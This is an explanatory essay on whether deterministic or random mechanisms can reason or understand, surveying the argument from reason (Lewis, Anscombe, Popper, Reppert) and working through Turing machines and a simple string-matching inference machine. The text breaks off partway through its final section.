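# Can a Deterministic or Random Mechanism Reason and Understand? The Dilemma Argument and the Turing-Machine Objection

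## Mechanism, chance and reasoning defined

Whether a machine could reason or understand is an old question in the philosophy of mind. It became a practical question too when computers began to do work that people had done by thinking. Most people who doubt that a machine could reason or understand point to things that current machines do badly, but two arguments are meant to hold however well a machine performs.

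The dilemma argument starts from the premise that every mechanism is either deterministic or random. According to the argument, a thought produced by fixed causes was bound to occur whether or not anything supported it, and a thought produced by chance occurred for no reason. But to reason is to believe something because of reasons. The conclusion is that no mechanism reasons, and that a being that does reason must contain some process that is neither deterministic nor random. The Greek philosopher Epicurus made an early argument of this kind, and the writer C. S. Lewis and the philosopher Karl Popper made modern ones.

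In the loop argument, a computer runs a program that consists only of the instruction "go back to the start", and repeats it forever. A person who reads the same instruction follows it once or twice, notices that it leads nowhere, and stops. The conclusion is that people are not machines of that kind and have an understanding that the machine lacks. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematician Roger Penrose have made related arguments from a theorem of logic, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth has made one from the difference between computers and living bodies.

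### Deterministic and random processes

A process is deterministic if its present state and its input fix its next state. The British mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), gave the example of a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever. With the lever off, position 1 leads to position 2, 2 leads to 3, and 3 leads back to 1. With the lever on, the wheel stays where it is. Anyone who knows these rules, the wheel's current position and how the lever will move can work out every later position.

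Philosophers apply the same idea to the world as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines the world as deterministic if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. This doesn't require that anyone can predict what will happen. In a chaotic system, a tiny error about the present grows until the forecast is worthless. Turing imagined an electron whose shift by a billionth of a centimetre decides whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Conversely, parts of a world that contains some chance may still be highly predictable. *Causal Determinism* concludes that predictability and determinism have no logical connection for finite beings, although Popper defined determinism in terms of predictability.

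A process is random if its present state and its input fix only the probabilities of its next state. Turing considered computers "with a random element", which have instructions such as throwing a die and storing the result. He added that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has such an element, because a machine that bases its choices on the digits of pi, which come from a fixed calculation, behaves in much the same way. In *Probability and Randomness*, the philosopher Antony Eagle distinguishes a random process, which involves genuine chance, from a random product, which is a disorderly sequence, whatever its origin. A random process can give an orderly product, as when a fair coin lands heads a hundred times in a row.

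Computers commonly use a pseudo-random generator in place of dice, which produces disorder without chance. A simple version takes the current number, multiplies it by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15. Each number determines the next, so starting from 7 always gives the same list, though someone who saw only the list might take it for a lottery draw. Serious generators use far larger numbers and better disguised rules, and no efficient test can distinguish the output of a good one from chance. Eagle nonetheless denies that such sequences are random in either of his senses, since chance did not produce them and a pattern underlies them. For the purposes of the dilemma argument, then, a computer that uses such a generator is still a deterministic machine.

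One can at least describe a process that fits neither definition, because its present state and input fix neither its next state nor the probabilities of its possible next states. Eagle quotes the philosopher of science John Earman, for whom a random process obeys probabilistic laws and does not run "wholly capriciously or haphazardly". A defender of the dilemma argument has to place reasoning among the processes that fit neither definition, and explain how it differs from caprice.

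### Turing machines and what is computable

"Computable" belongs to a different distinction, and its standard definition uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer that Turing described in a 1936 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes the machine as having a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol. At every step the machine scans one square. Its state and the symbol on that square determine what it prints there, whether it moves one square left, one square right or stays where it is, and which state it enters next. A finite table lists all these rules. In the table below, the machine leaves every symbol unchanged, and a 0 marks an empty square.

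| State | If the square holds 1 | If the square holds 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | move right, enter state B | stop |
| B | move right, enter state A | do not move, remain in state B |

Suppose a tape is empty except for two adjacent 1s, and the machine starts in state A on the left one. After one step it is in state B on the right one. After two steps it is in state A on the empty square to the right of both, where the entry is "stop".

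If the machine starts on a single 1, its first step takes it to the empty square in state B. The entry for that case leaves the square, state and tape unchanged, so the machine repeats that step forever.

Some machines run forever without repeating themselves in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one that starts on a blank tape and prints 0 and 1 alternately, moving right after each symbol. It alternates between two states, but the row of symbols keeps growing, so the machine never returns to a complete situation it has been in before. Comparing each situation with the earlier ones will therefore show that the machine that idles on the empty square never stops, but it won't show this for the machine that prints. No Turing machine solves the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

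A function is computable if some Turing machine can work out its values, however much time and tape it needs. Computing some of these functions would take more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Turing modeled the machine on a human clerk calculating with pencil and paper. The Church-Turing thesis, which computer scientists widely accept, is that a Turing machine can do whatever such a clerk can do by a fixed method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* warns against taking the thesis to claim more than this. Whether a Turing machine could simulate every physical process is a separate, open question.

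So a process might be deterministic without being computable. In *On the calculating power of Laplace's demon*, the computer scientist John Longley distinguishes a future that the laws fix from one that somebody could work out by a computable procedure. He credits Penrose with the suggestion that laws that fix the future without making it computable might matter to consciousness. The usual mathematical example comes from Pour-El and Richards, who in 1981 studied the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions. They found a computable starting wave for which the equation fixes exactly one wave a unit of time later, and that later wave is not computable. According to the chapter *Determinism, Mechanism, and Effective Computability*, this does not happen with waves in one dimension, and even in three the later wave counts as computable if one measures the closeness of an approximation by energy.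 No one knows whether such a starting wave is physically possible.

The same chapter covers the reverse case, a machine whose table allows a choice of moves at each step. Relaxing determinism in this way does not let a machine compute any function that an ordinary Turing machine cannot, because the ordinary machine can try the possible choices one after another.

"Uncomputable" can also describe a question about a deterministic system's whole endless path, even when its law of motion is ordinary. In *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, Miranda and Ramos (2025) proved that a single ball on a flat table with fixed, specially shaped walls can imitate any Turing machine. The ball leaves each wall at the angle at which it arrived, yet no algorithm can decide, in general, whether its path will ever repeat.

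### Reasoning, symbols and meaning

A sequence of states, even an orderly one, is not enough for reasoning. Turing's wheel moves from position 1 to position 2, but nobody would say that it infers position 2 from position 1.

To infer something, in the sense that matters here, is to come to believe it because of premises that one takes to support it. Suppose Anna wakes, sees that the roofs, the street and the garden are all wet, and concludes that it rained in the night. Ben slips on the stairs, hits his head, and comes round convinced of the same thing. If it did rain, both are right, but only Anna has inferred it, because she believes it on the basis of what she saw and Ben believes it because of the blow. If everything outside had been dry, Anna would not have reached her belief, but Ben would still have his. Even if Ben looked out and saw the wet roofs, he might go on believing in the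 rain only because of the blow. He would then have a good reason for his belief but would not hold it for that reason. According to the dilemma argument, no deterministic or random process can ever be an inference in this sense.

Premises and conclusions are about something, so they involve semantics as well as syntax. Syntax concerns the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics concerns what the symbols mean. The rule table above is all syntax. A machine's marks represent numbers only if people supply an interpretation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does for a machine that adds. If a row of *n* marks stands for the number *n*, the machine above stops for even numbers and runs for ever on odd ones. The Encyclopedia uses *n* + 1 marks for the number *n*, so that zero gets a mark too. Under that convention, the same machine stops for odd numbers and runs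 for ever on even ones. Rules are sound if they never lead from truths to a falsehood, so soundness depends on semantics. The rule "If the machine stops, write down that the number is even" is sound under the first convention and unsound under the second. Ordinary reasoning often isn't sound in this strict sense. Inferring "the roofs are wet" from "it rained" and "if it rained, the roofs are wet" is sound. Anna was also reasoning when she inferred rain from wet roofs, even though her conclusion would have been false if a fire crew had wet them with hoses instead.

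### Three senses of "understanding"

A pupil who learns that the sum of two odd numbers is even may understand this in three senses. She may be able to use the rule reliably and flexibly, applying it to numbers she has never met, recognising it in unfamiliar wording, and noticing when a classmate's sum breaks it. She may also grasp why the rule is true. Each odd number of things makes pairs with one left over, and the two left over make another pair. Finally, she may consciously experience the rule's meaning. This experience is most noticeable when it is missing, as when she hears the rule in a language she does not know.

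A person can have some of these without the others. In a 1945 design document quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing wrote that his planned computer would solve problems that human clerks could solve "working to fixed rules, and without understanding". Such a clerk is awake and takes in the words of the instructions, but can lack any idea of why the method works, and probably also the flexibility to continue when the rules don't cover a case.

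Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, treats AI as the study of whether, and how far, cognition is computable, and includes understanding in cognition. He connects the question of whether a computer would "really" understand with the difference between simulating a thing and doing it. That difference sometimes disappears, as when a program that composes in the style of Bach really does write music. Whether it disappears for understanding depends on what "understanding" means. If it means reliable and flexible use, a perfect simulation would be the real thing, but it is much less obvious that a perfect simulation of conscious experience would be conscious. John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese only by following rules, draws on doubts about whether handling symbols ever amounts to understanding them.

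In the dilemma argument, "understand" has to mean grasping why something is so. Its defenders can accept that a machine has any amount of skill, because their objection is about what its conclusions are based on. The argument does not depend on conscious experience either, since Anna and Ben are both conscious but only one of them reasoned.

The loop argument initially needs only reliable and flexible use. An onlooker can observe someone leaving a pointless task, and a machine that never leaves one has failed to adapt. The argument's defenders often also claim that the person stops because she sees why the instruction can never end, in which case they too are relying on a grasp of why. Observing that she stopped does not establish this, since a person who got bored would also have left the loop. To reach a conclusion about conscious experience, either argument would need a further premise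 connecting experience with reasoning or with the ability to stop.

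## The argument that a caused belief cannot be a reasoned one

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, remarked that a person who thinks everything happens by necessity cannot criticise someone who denies it, since he must admit that the denial also happened by necessity. In *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*, Popper (1977) traces the argument back at least to this remark. He suggests the argument may have been Epicurus's main reason for believing that atoms sometimes swerve from their paths.

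By itself, the remark is a weak objection to determinism. A determinist can agree that her opponent could not have said anything else and still point out that what he said is false. Her criticism may even help change his mind, since an objection can be one of the causes of a person's beliefs in a deterministic world. The remark needs a further premise that explains why nobody should take seriously a belief with a certain kind of cause.

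The biologist J. B. S. Haldane offered such a premise. If the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his thinking, he wrote in *Possible Worlds* (1927), he would have no reason to suppose that his beliefs were true, and so no reason to suppose that his brain consisted of atoms. In 1932 he wrote more briefly that opinions resulting from chemical processes in the brain are "determined by the laws of chemistry, not of logic". Unlike Epicurus, who had objected to necessity, Haldane objected to the kind of law involved, so his argument would be no weaker if the laws of chemistry fixed only probabilities. The British politician Arthur Balfour had already used similar reasoning to defend belief in God, as the philosopher Victor Reppert (1998) notes in *The Argument from Reason*.

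Lewis quoted Haldane in the third chapter of *Miracles* (1947). He was arguing there against naturalists, who believe that nature is a single system of interlocking events and that nothing else exists. If they are right, every event, including a person's coming to believe something, has an explanation in terms of that system. Lewis avoided resting his case on atoms, because he thought the problem was that a belief's causes, material or not, compelled a person to hold it without giving him any reason to.

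Lewis compared two explanations of why a man thinks a certain dog is dangerous. In one, the man has often seen it muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. In the other, a black dog bit him in childhood, and this dog is black. The childhood bite may be the more powerful cause, but a listener who learns of it loses confidence in the man's opinion. Lewis thought people generally discount a belief when they learn that it has this kind of cause. They stop listening to someone who reports snakes in the house once they know he has delirium tremens, and a friend's gloom about European politics worries them less when they hear about his bad liver.

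Reppert (2006), in *The Argument from Reason and Lewis's Post-Anscombe Revision*, sets out the argument in numbered steps. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. If irrational causes fully explain a thought, the thought is not valid.
2. If naturalism is true, irrational causes fully explain every thought.
3. So if naturalism is true, no thought is valid.
4. In that case the thought that naturalism is true is not valid either.
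5. People ought to reject any thesis whose truth would make belief in it invalid, and to accept its denial.
6. So people ought to reject naturalism and accept its denial.

"Valid" applies here to thinking in general and means roughly that the thinking is a way of finding out the truth.

Lewis expected the naturalist to argue that ancestors whose habits of thought happened to lead them to the truth survived more often, so natural selection has made their descendants fairly reliable thinkers. He answered that people know about heredity and selection only by inference, and that the step from "useful" to "true" is another inference, so the naturalist relies on the reasoning that is in question. But every defence of reasoning uses reasoning, and so does every attack on it. Lewis accepted this and concluded that everyone has to start by trusting reasoning and then ask which accounts of the world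 are consistent with it. If so, the naturalist is as entitled to use inference as Lewis is.

Lewis said little about chance in the chapter. He had heard that physicists believed individual particles move at random. If so, he reasoned, the particles are not part of the interlocking system, and naturalism is already false. He doubted that the physicists really meant this, and he did not base his argument on it. The point would not count against a naturalist who treats chance events as part of nature. But she would still have to answer the rest of the argument, since a random event in the brain gives nobody a reason for anything.

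### What a causal explanation leaves open

On 2 February 1948 Elizabeth Anscombe, a young philosopher and pupil of Ludwig Wittgenstein, read a reply to Lewis at Oxford's Socratic Club, of which he was president. She was a devout Catholic and saw no good reason to be a naturalist, so she claimed only that Lewis's argument could not refute naturalism, not that naturalism was true.

Anscombe's simplest objection was that Lewis failed to distinguish irrational causes from non-rational ones. Wishful thinking, prejudice and delirium are irrational causes because they lead people to believe things against the evidence or without any. The firing of a nerve cell is merely non-rational, since it conflicts with no evidence and occurs in good and bad thinking alike. According to *What Lewis Really Did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011), she held that a cause gives grounds for doubt only when it is known to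 produce unreasonable beliefs. People distrust a man with delirium tremens because they know that such patients report snakes where there are none. They have no similar reason to distrust a belief just because nerve cells caused it. Lewis's argument works only if one confuses the two kinds of cause, because it is plausible that irrational causes can discredit a thought, but naturalism implies only that thoughts have non-rational causes.

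She also asked what Lewis could mean by "valid". People learn the word by contrasting good pieces of reasoning with bad ones. Given that rain wets roofs, it is logically valid to infer wet roofs from rain, but not rain from wet roofs. We can establish this without examining a brain, and no discovery about brains could overturn it. Anscombe thought that once a person has drawn this distinction, asking whether valid reasoning is "really valid" raises no further question.

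This removes a general doubt about reasoning, but Lewis could reply that he had no such doubt. He assumed that people reason well and asked whether they could if naturalism were true. Also, showing that an argument is valid on paper does not show that anyone has reasoned by it, because an inference, as Reppert insists, is something a person does.

Anscombe's main objection was that "because" introduces answers to several different questions. Suppose someone asks why Anna, who woke to wet roofs, believes that it rained in the night. A neurologist could describe the processes in her brain. A logician could explain how the wet roofs, street and garden support her conclusion. A friend could say that she always looks out of the window first thing. Each may answer its own question completely without ruling out the others. Anscombe complained, in a sentence that Reppert quotes, that Lewis treated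 explanation as "everywhere the same one definite requirement", so that once it was met there was nothing more to say.

In a 1985 talk, Anscombe compared the thinker with a printed book. The printing machinery fixes every word, yet no one concludes from this that the book's claims are false or its arguments bad. *Anscombe's commentary on her exchange with Lewis* (Reppert, 2017) reproduces Gregory Bassham's summary of the talk. The comparison shows that a good argument can have a completely mechanical history. But the book's author did the reasoning, and the words are in that order because the author had reasons for putting them there.

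Separating grounds from causes so sharply also makes it hard to say how Anna's belief differs from Ben's. If Ben sees the wet roofs too, but still believes in the rain only because of the blow to his head, the roofs support his belief exactly as they support Anna's, so the logician's explanation is the same for both. The difference is that the wet roofs led Anna to her belief, which looks like a fact about causes. Reppert also finds Anscombe's separation of justification from causation implausible. He adds that most naturalists now side with the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that a person's reasons can be among the causes of what she does.

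### How grounds could make a difference

Lewis immediately accepted the criticisms of his use of "irrational" and "valid" in a note published with Anscombe's paper. For a new edition of *Miracles* in 1960, he kept the first six paragraphs of the chapter and replaced the other ten with twenty-five new ones. By Smilde's count, "valid" and "validity" drop from eighteen appearances to six, and "irrational" disappears. Lewis also changed the chapter's title from "The Self-Contradiction of the Naturalist" to "The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism".

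The new version starts from the ambiguity of "because" that Anscombe had pointed out. "The roofs are wet because it rained" gives a cause, while "It must have rained, because the roofs are wet" gives a ground, since the wet roofs did not make it rain. Lewis asked how a belief's grounds are connected with its causes. The occurrence of a belief is an event, so on the naturalist's view it has a cause, which has an earlier cause, and so on back to the beginning of the world. That chain seems to be enough to produce the belief, so Lewis asked how "such a trifle as lack of logical grounds" could prevent it, and how the existence of grounds could promote it.

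Lewis thought that in reasoning, one thought must lead to another because the thinker sees that the first is a ground for the second. He went further and claimed that in an act of knowing, only the thing known can determine the thought. In his comparison, reported by Reppert, a ringing in the ears gives a person knowledge if a ringing object causes it, but not if tinnitus does. Lewis held that naturalism leaves no room for such acts. Natural selection can remove harmful responses and multiply useful ones, but he did not think the responses could ever become insights, however good they became.

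The comparison with hearing does not support so strong a claim. A bell moves the air, the air moves the eardrum, and nerves carry a signal to the brain. All of these causes are non-rational, yet the listener still hears the bell, because the sound in her head depends on it. If the bell had been silent, she would have heard nothing. Tinnitus, by contrast, goes on whether or not a bell rings. A naturalist can therefore look for a similar dependence of a belief on its ground, without needing to find a thought that has no physical causes.

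Anscombe thought the new chapter was a real improvement. In the introduction to her 1981 collected papers, she maintained that her criticisms had been right but admitted that in making them she too had failed to recognise how deep the problem was. She complained that Lewis had not explored his idea of an act of knowing determined only by what is known, and in the 1985 talk she called the idea "damnably obscure". But she thought nobody had yet answered his question about how grounds are connected with a belief actually occurring. J. R. Lucas, who took part in a 1969 re-run of the debate with Anscombe present, was more confident on Lewis's behalf. He believed that Gödel's theorem could make an argument of this kind watertight, according to Smilde's *Notes to 'What Lewis really did to Miracles'*.

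### Computers and the standards of logic

By 1940 Haldane had become a materialist, but his essay explaining why did not answer his own earlier argument. He answered it in 1954, after Lewis had given it a new audience, in an article titled "I Repent an Error". According to a summary by Benjamin Fain, relayed in Reppert's *Haldane vs. Haldane* (2023), Haldane now thought that a brain, like a computer, could obey the laws of physics and also work in full accordance with the laws of logic.

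The computer does refute Haldane's old inference, since physical or chemical laws can determine a result that accords with logic. This does not settle whether the computer reasons, because a belief can accord with the evidence without being inferred from it. Ben's belief about the rain accords with the evidence of the wet roofs, but he did not infer it from them.

Popper accepted the counterexample but thought he could repair the argument. He had argued in a lecture on clouds and clocks that chance was no better a basis for reason than determinism, and he wanted an alternative to both. His revised version, in *The Self and Its Brain*, a book he wrote with the neurophysiologist John Eccles, is a dialogue between a physicalist and an interactionist. The physicalist thinks that only physical things exist. The interactionist thinks that minds and abstract objects, such as theories and standards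 of logic, also exist and affect the physical world. Popper called these abstract objects World 3.

The interactionist points out that people used a great deal of logic and mathematics to design the computer to work logically. The physicalist replies that natural selection, learning and schooling have shaped the brain in much the same way, and the interactionist makes a large concession by agreeing that they played a part. A machine's history explains how it came to work logically, but the machine then runs without further help from its designers. If selection and learning can produce a brain that works logically, the existence of computer engineers is no evidence that anything non-physical operates in a computer or in a brain.

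Popper raises a deeper question about mistakes. Computers and brains both go wrong, and the interactionist asks what standard we judge them by. The physicalist first suggests other computers or logic textbooks, but these contain mistakes too. He then suggests the principles that nearly all logicians accept. The interactionist asks whether logicians accept these principles because they are valid, or whether they are valid because logicians accept them. If the physicalist chooses the first answer, he admits that validity is something beyond what logicians do.

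So the physicalist appeals to usefulness instead, arguing that the proper standards are habits of speech and belief that have helped people survive. The interactionist objects that a valid inference always preserves truth but not always usefulness, because it can lead from a highly useful theory to a triviality such as 1 = 1. The physicalist also proposes building a logical computer and defining the standards of logic as the relations between its input and output. But that computer could break down too, and its errors would then count as correct logic under this definition.

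The interactionist offers his own definition, that an inference is valid if and only if it has no counterexample, meaning an inference of the same logical form with true premises and a false conclusion. If a machine printed "All cats are animals, all dogs are animals, so all cats are dogs", this would be a mistake even if every computer and logician endorsed it.

Popper also argues that working logically is not a purely physical property. Two computers can both work logically however much they differ physically, while a tiny physical difference can make one of two similar computers fail. He adds that working logically has physical effects, since it is useful for survival, and he concludes that abstract standards must be real. He accepts that materialism might be true, but says a materialist has no right to claim the support of rational argument.

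Popper is right that validity is not the same as the behaviour of any machine, book or group of people, and his physicalist, who denies that there are abstract standards, has no good reply. But the dilemma argument is about processes, and a person can hold that every process in the brain is physical while accepting that some forms of inference have counterexamples and others do not. The standards themselves don't need to exert any force. An arch stands because its shape meets a geometrical condition, which arches of brick and of steel can both meet, but all the forces in the arch come from the bricks or the steel. In the same way, the structure of a computer's circuits can keep it from deriving false conclusions from true premises.

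A narrower version of Popper's question remains. A machine that gives 13 as the sum of 7 and 5 is either a faulty adding machine or a working machine that does something other than add, and we can't tell which from a description of its circuits. For a computer, the purposes of its makers and users determine the answer. A mechanist has to find something that determines it for a brain, and natural selection and learning are so far only suggestions about where to look.

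### Beliefs that cause other beliefs

Reppert has spent much of his career rebuilding Lewis's argument. His central premise is that if non-rational causes can fully explain a belief, then nobody has rationally inferred it. This version no longer mentions irrational causes. Reppert assumes that people do reason, so he doesn't have to refute sceptics about reason, which a theist may be no better able to do than anyone else. He then asks which view of the world best explains the fact that people reason, and answers that a rational God created the world.

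In his 1998 essay, Reppert lists what must be true for an argument to persuade someone. Among other things, people must be able to understand sentences and see logical connections, and accepting one statement must be able to cause them to accept another because of what the first one means. The materialist he has in mind holds that physical causes have no purposes, that nothing non-physical affects the physical world, and that the physical facts fix all the others. Reppert denies that anyone could be persuaded in this way if that materialist were right.

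Anscombe argued that several explanations can be true of one event. Reppert agrees, but asks what makes them fit together. A physicist could describe every particle of a round peg going into a round hole without mentioning pegs or holes, and the arrangement of the particles would still guarantee that a peg went into a hole. The paper and ink of a banknote do not guarantee that it is money, because that depends on conventions, and therefore on minds. Reppert thinks a computer is like the banknote, because its states stand for chess moves or sentences only by convention. He quotes the philosopher William Hasker, who calls a computer "merely an extension of the rationality of its designers and users".

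Conventions also seem to be the wrong kind of thing to cause a belief. A baseball breaks a window because of its weight and speed, and it makes no difference that a famous pitcher once used it. Reppert argues that if a belief's meaning were a matter of convention, it could no more cause another belief than the ball's history could break the window. So the materialist has to show that the meaning of a brain state depends on physical structure, as a wall depends on its bricks. Reppert doubts that anyone can, because logical connections hold necessarily and everywhere, whereas the laws of physics might have been different and sometimes lead people into contradictions. He also asks what particular experience could have taught anyone that contradictions are false everywhere, from Houston to the furthest nebulae.

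Lewis's revised argument, unlike Reppert's, relies on the mere existence of a causal explanation for a belief. Peter van Inwagen (2019) criticizes this reliance in *Argument C. S. Lewisa przeciwko naturalizmowi*, the Polish translation of a 2011 article. Like Anscombe, he is a Christian who rejects naturalism but thinks that Lewis failed to refute it. He considers several answers to the question of why someone believes that the earth is round. "Because its shadow on the moon always has a circular edge" gives a ground. "Because my parents and teachers drummed it into me" gives a cause, and plausibly one that leaves no room for reasoning. "Because the state of the universe long ago and the laws of physics made it inevitable" also gives a cause. If naturalism is true and the laws are deterministic, every belief has a remote cause of this kind, but that does not settle whether every belief also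 has a cause like being drummed in by parents and teachers.

Van Inwagen then describes a woman, Phoebe, who believes that Lewis fought in the First World War. She believes it because she thinks that he said so in his autobiography, and that nobody puts easily detectable falsehoods into an autobiography. If naturalism is true and Phoebe has beliefs at all, then her having these beliefs is a fact about the physical world, and two such facts could cause a third. The state of the universe millions of years ago could have caused her conclusion by causing the two beliefs that led her to it. Van Inwagen compares this with a murder in which a husband's jealousy leads to arsenic on the sugar, then arsenic in his wife's tea, then the failure of her organs. The jealousy does not make the arsenic irrelevant. Phoebe's belief about the autobiography is likewise a link in a causal chain, so a ground is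 not a "trifle" that one could remove while the chain ran on as before.

This is enough to defeat the claim that a remote physical cause excludes a reason. Van Inwagen likens himself to a defence lawyer, who need only show that the prosecution has not made its case, so he does not try to prove that naturalism and reasoning are compatible. He assumes, as Lewis did, that a physical thing can have beliefs, which leaves open Reppert's question about how the meaning of those beliefs could matter. A belief can also help to cause another without being the reason for it. Suppose that Ben had seen the wet roofs before his fall, and slipped because he was hurrying down to bring in the washing. His belief about the roofs would then have helped to cause his belief about the rain, but he would not have inferred the second belief from the first.

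In *Critical Review of Victor Reppert's Defense of the Argument from Reason*, the naturalist Richard Carrier (2004) argues that Reppert's premise excludes every possible explanation of inference by non-rational causes. Reppert would therefore have to show that naturalists could never find such an explanation, not just that they haven't found one yet. Carrier also objects to how Lewis and Reppert use cases like the black dog. Even if all sorts of bad beliefs have merely physical causes, it doesn't follow that every belief with such causes is bad. In his view, a belief is dubious when the process behind it is not good at finding truths, and one cannot discover this by learning that the process is causal.

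Carrier also offers his own explanation, in which the brain is a computer that builds models of the world and calculates how confident to be that each model matches it. The result of one calculation becomes the input to another. He considers a proposition to be the content or output of such a model, so its content has physical effects. He thinks people discovered the laws of logic much as they discovered how to grow cabbages, and that these laws are rules for successful computation and communication.

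Carrier's objections to the premise succeed, but his own account does not adequately address Reppert's main point. The output of one stage in a brain clearly affects the next, but Reppert asks whether it does so because of what it means. Calling the output a proposition assumes the answer. A good record of finding truths is not the same as reasoning either, since a thermometer has such a record and draws no conclusions. Carrier's account still needs to explain how symbols with meanings can drive a machine. However, Reppert's premise requires that no such explanation is possible, and his argument does not show this.

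Lewis's critics can still accept one premise of his question, that on a mechanist view of reasoning, a ground must make a difference to the conclusion. The process in Anna's brain must be one that would have ended differently if her grounds had been different. For instance, if she had also seen a fire crew rolling up its hoses in the street, she would have blamed the hoses, while Ben would still have believed it had rained.

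## How a deterministic machine can draw valid inferences

In 1651 the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that reasoning "is but reckoning". The idea had little influence on psychology until there were electronic computers, and Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic Engines*, describes one of the obstacles. A rule of reasoning applies to thoughts because of what they mean, so it seems that something in the head must understand the thoughts before it can apply the rule. But that something would be a little person who is already a thinker, and a theory that relies on such a person does not explain thinking.

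The main mechanist answer comes from Turing, Jerry Fodor and Haugeland. Some rules mention only the shapes of symbols, yet are sound when the symbols have their ordinary meanings. A device that follows such rules will draw only true conclusions from true premises, even though it responds only to shape. Fodor, an American philosopher, thought the mind works this way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he took thinking to be computation over representations in the brain that are structured much like sentences. Collins writes in the journal *Pli* that Fodor gave Turing the credit and thought nobody else had ever had a good idea about cognition.

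Haugeland compares such a device with a game that plays itself. The pieces, the starting position and the legal moves define a game like chess or peg solitaire. It doesn't matter what the pieces mean or what they are made of, so one could play peg solitaire with marbles, or with helicopters on a big enough board. Algebra and logic are games of this kind too, except that people also read the pieces as statements. Haugeland says that if you take care of the syntax, "the semantics will take care of itself". If every statement in the starting position is true and every legal move preserves truth, a player who attends only to the rules will never reach a false statement.

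### A machine that matches strings

Suppose a machine stores a short list of lines and does the following:

1. It finds a line of the form "if … then …".
2. It copies the symbols between "if" and "then" into box A.
3. It copies the symbols after "then" into box B.
4. It compares the contents of box A, symbol by symbol, with each of the other lines.
5. If one of them matches exactly, it adds the contents of box B to the list. If none does, it stops.

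When the machine receives the lines "P" and "if P then Q", it puts the "P" from the second line in box A and the "Q" in box B. The first line matches box A, so the machine writes "Q". No step refers to truth or to what the letters stand for.

The rule is nevertheless sound. In the simple sense that logicians give to "if", the sentence "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So if both original lines are true, Q must also be true, because otherwise the second line would be false. This holds whatever sentences replace P and Q. For example, from "it rained" and "if it rained then the roofs are wet", the machine writes "the roofs are wet".

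Now change one letter at a time:

| Lines at the start | Does a line match box A? | Line the machine adds |
|---|---|---|
| P; if P then Q | yes | Q |
| R; if P then Q | no | none |
| P; if P then S | yes | S |
| Q; if P then Q | no | none |

A faulty machine that prints "Q" whenever somebody bangs its case would give the same output as the string machine if it were banged while holding the lines in the top row. But it would also print "Q" if it were banged while holding the lines in any of the other three rows. The string machine resembles Anna because different premises would have led it to a different conclusion, whereas the faulty machine resembles Ben.

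Given its premises, the string machine was bound to write "Q", but it would not have written "Q" without them. The dilemma argument is therefore wrong to claim that a thought with fixed causes was bound to occur whether or not anything supported it. Determinism implies that the same machine always produces the same result from the same premises, but the result can still depend on those premises.

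A deterministic machine can also draw invalid inferences. If an engineer swaps the two boxes, the machine looks for a match with the part after "then" and writes the part before it. From "the roofs are wet" and "if it rained then the roofs are wet", it now writes "it rained", which is false if the roofs are wet only because a fire crew hosed the street. This machine has the same parts as the original and is just as deterministic, but its rule is unsound.

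Rapaport mentions an early program that worked on such principles, the Logic Theorist. It proved theorems in propositional logic, the logic of "if", "and", "or" and "not". Its makers wrote it by watching how people proved such theorems, and showed it at the 1956 conference that gave artificial intelligence its name.

A prover has to choose which steps to take, because the rules of logic determine which steps are permissible but almost never which one to take. From "P" alone, for example, one may infer "P or Q", "P or R" and so on without end. Haugeland treats the machine as two machines, one that generates the legal moves and one that chooses among them, and their combined state determines what happens next. The chooser usually has to rely on rules of thumb. An average chess position has some thirty legal moves, so a machine that looked forty moves ahead would have to examine about 10¹²⁰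 possibilities. It may instead follow a rule such as "never trade a queen for a pawn", which occasionally loses a game, so the machine can make mistakes at chess even when it is working exactly as it should.

Anna's own inference, from wet roofs to rain, also goes beyond sound rules. Philosophers call it abduction, or inference to the best explanation, and Fodor came to doubt that his theory could account for it. Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, reports Fodor's claim that Turing machines cannot match people at abduction. He replies that a mind can be a computational system without having a Turing machine's architecture. Computers now routinely suggest the most likely cause of an engine fault or a set of symptoms, so Fodor's doubt no longer looks plausible as a claim about what computers can produce. But the semantics is guaranteed to take care of itself only when the rules are sound.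 For abduction, a mechanist can claim only that a rule is usually right.

### Whether the meaning does any work

Brook (2007), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, describes computation as an operation on symbols that depends only on their form, not their content. This invites the objection that physics alone seems to determine a machine's output, and that meaning has no effect on it. The string machine wrote "Q" because of the shapes of some marks, and ultimately because of voltages in its circuits. If "P" had meant that pigs fly, or had meant nothing, the voltages and the output would have been the same. If brains are machines of this sort, the meaning of Anna's belief about the roofs has no more effect on her conclusion than a baseball's history has on whether it breaks a window.

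The standard reply, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, is that a thought affects other thoughts through its form. If form corresponds to meaning, the effects will fit the meaning. But this shows only that the causal relations between thoughts match the relations between their meanings. *Does Semantics Run the Psyche* (2015) distinguishes thinking that merely has this match from thinking in which the relations between meanings shape the causal relations. Reasoning seems to be the second kind, and philosophers have proposed three ways a physical system could do it.

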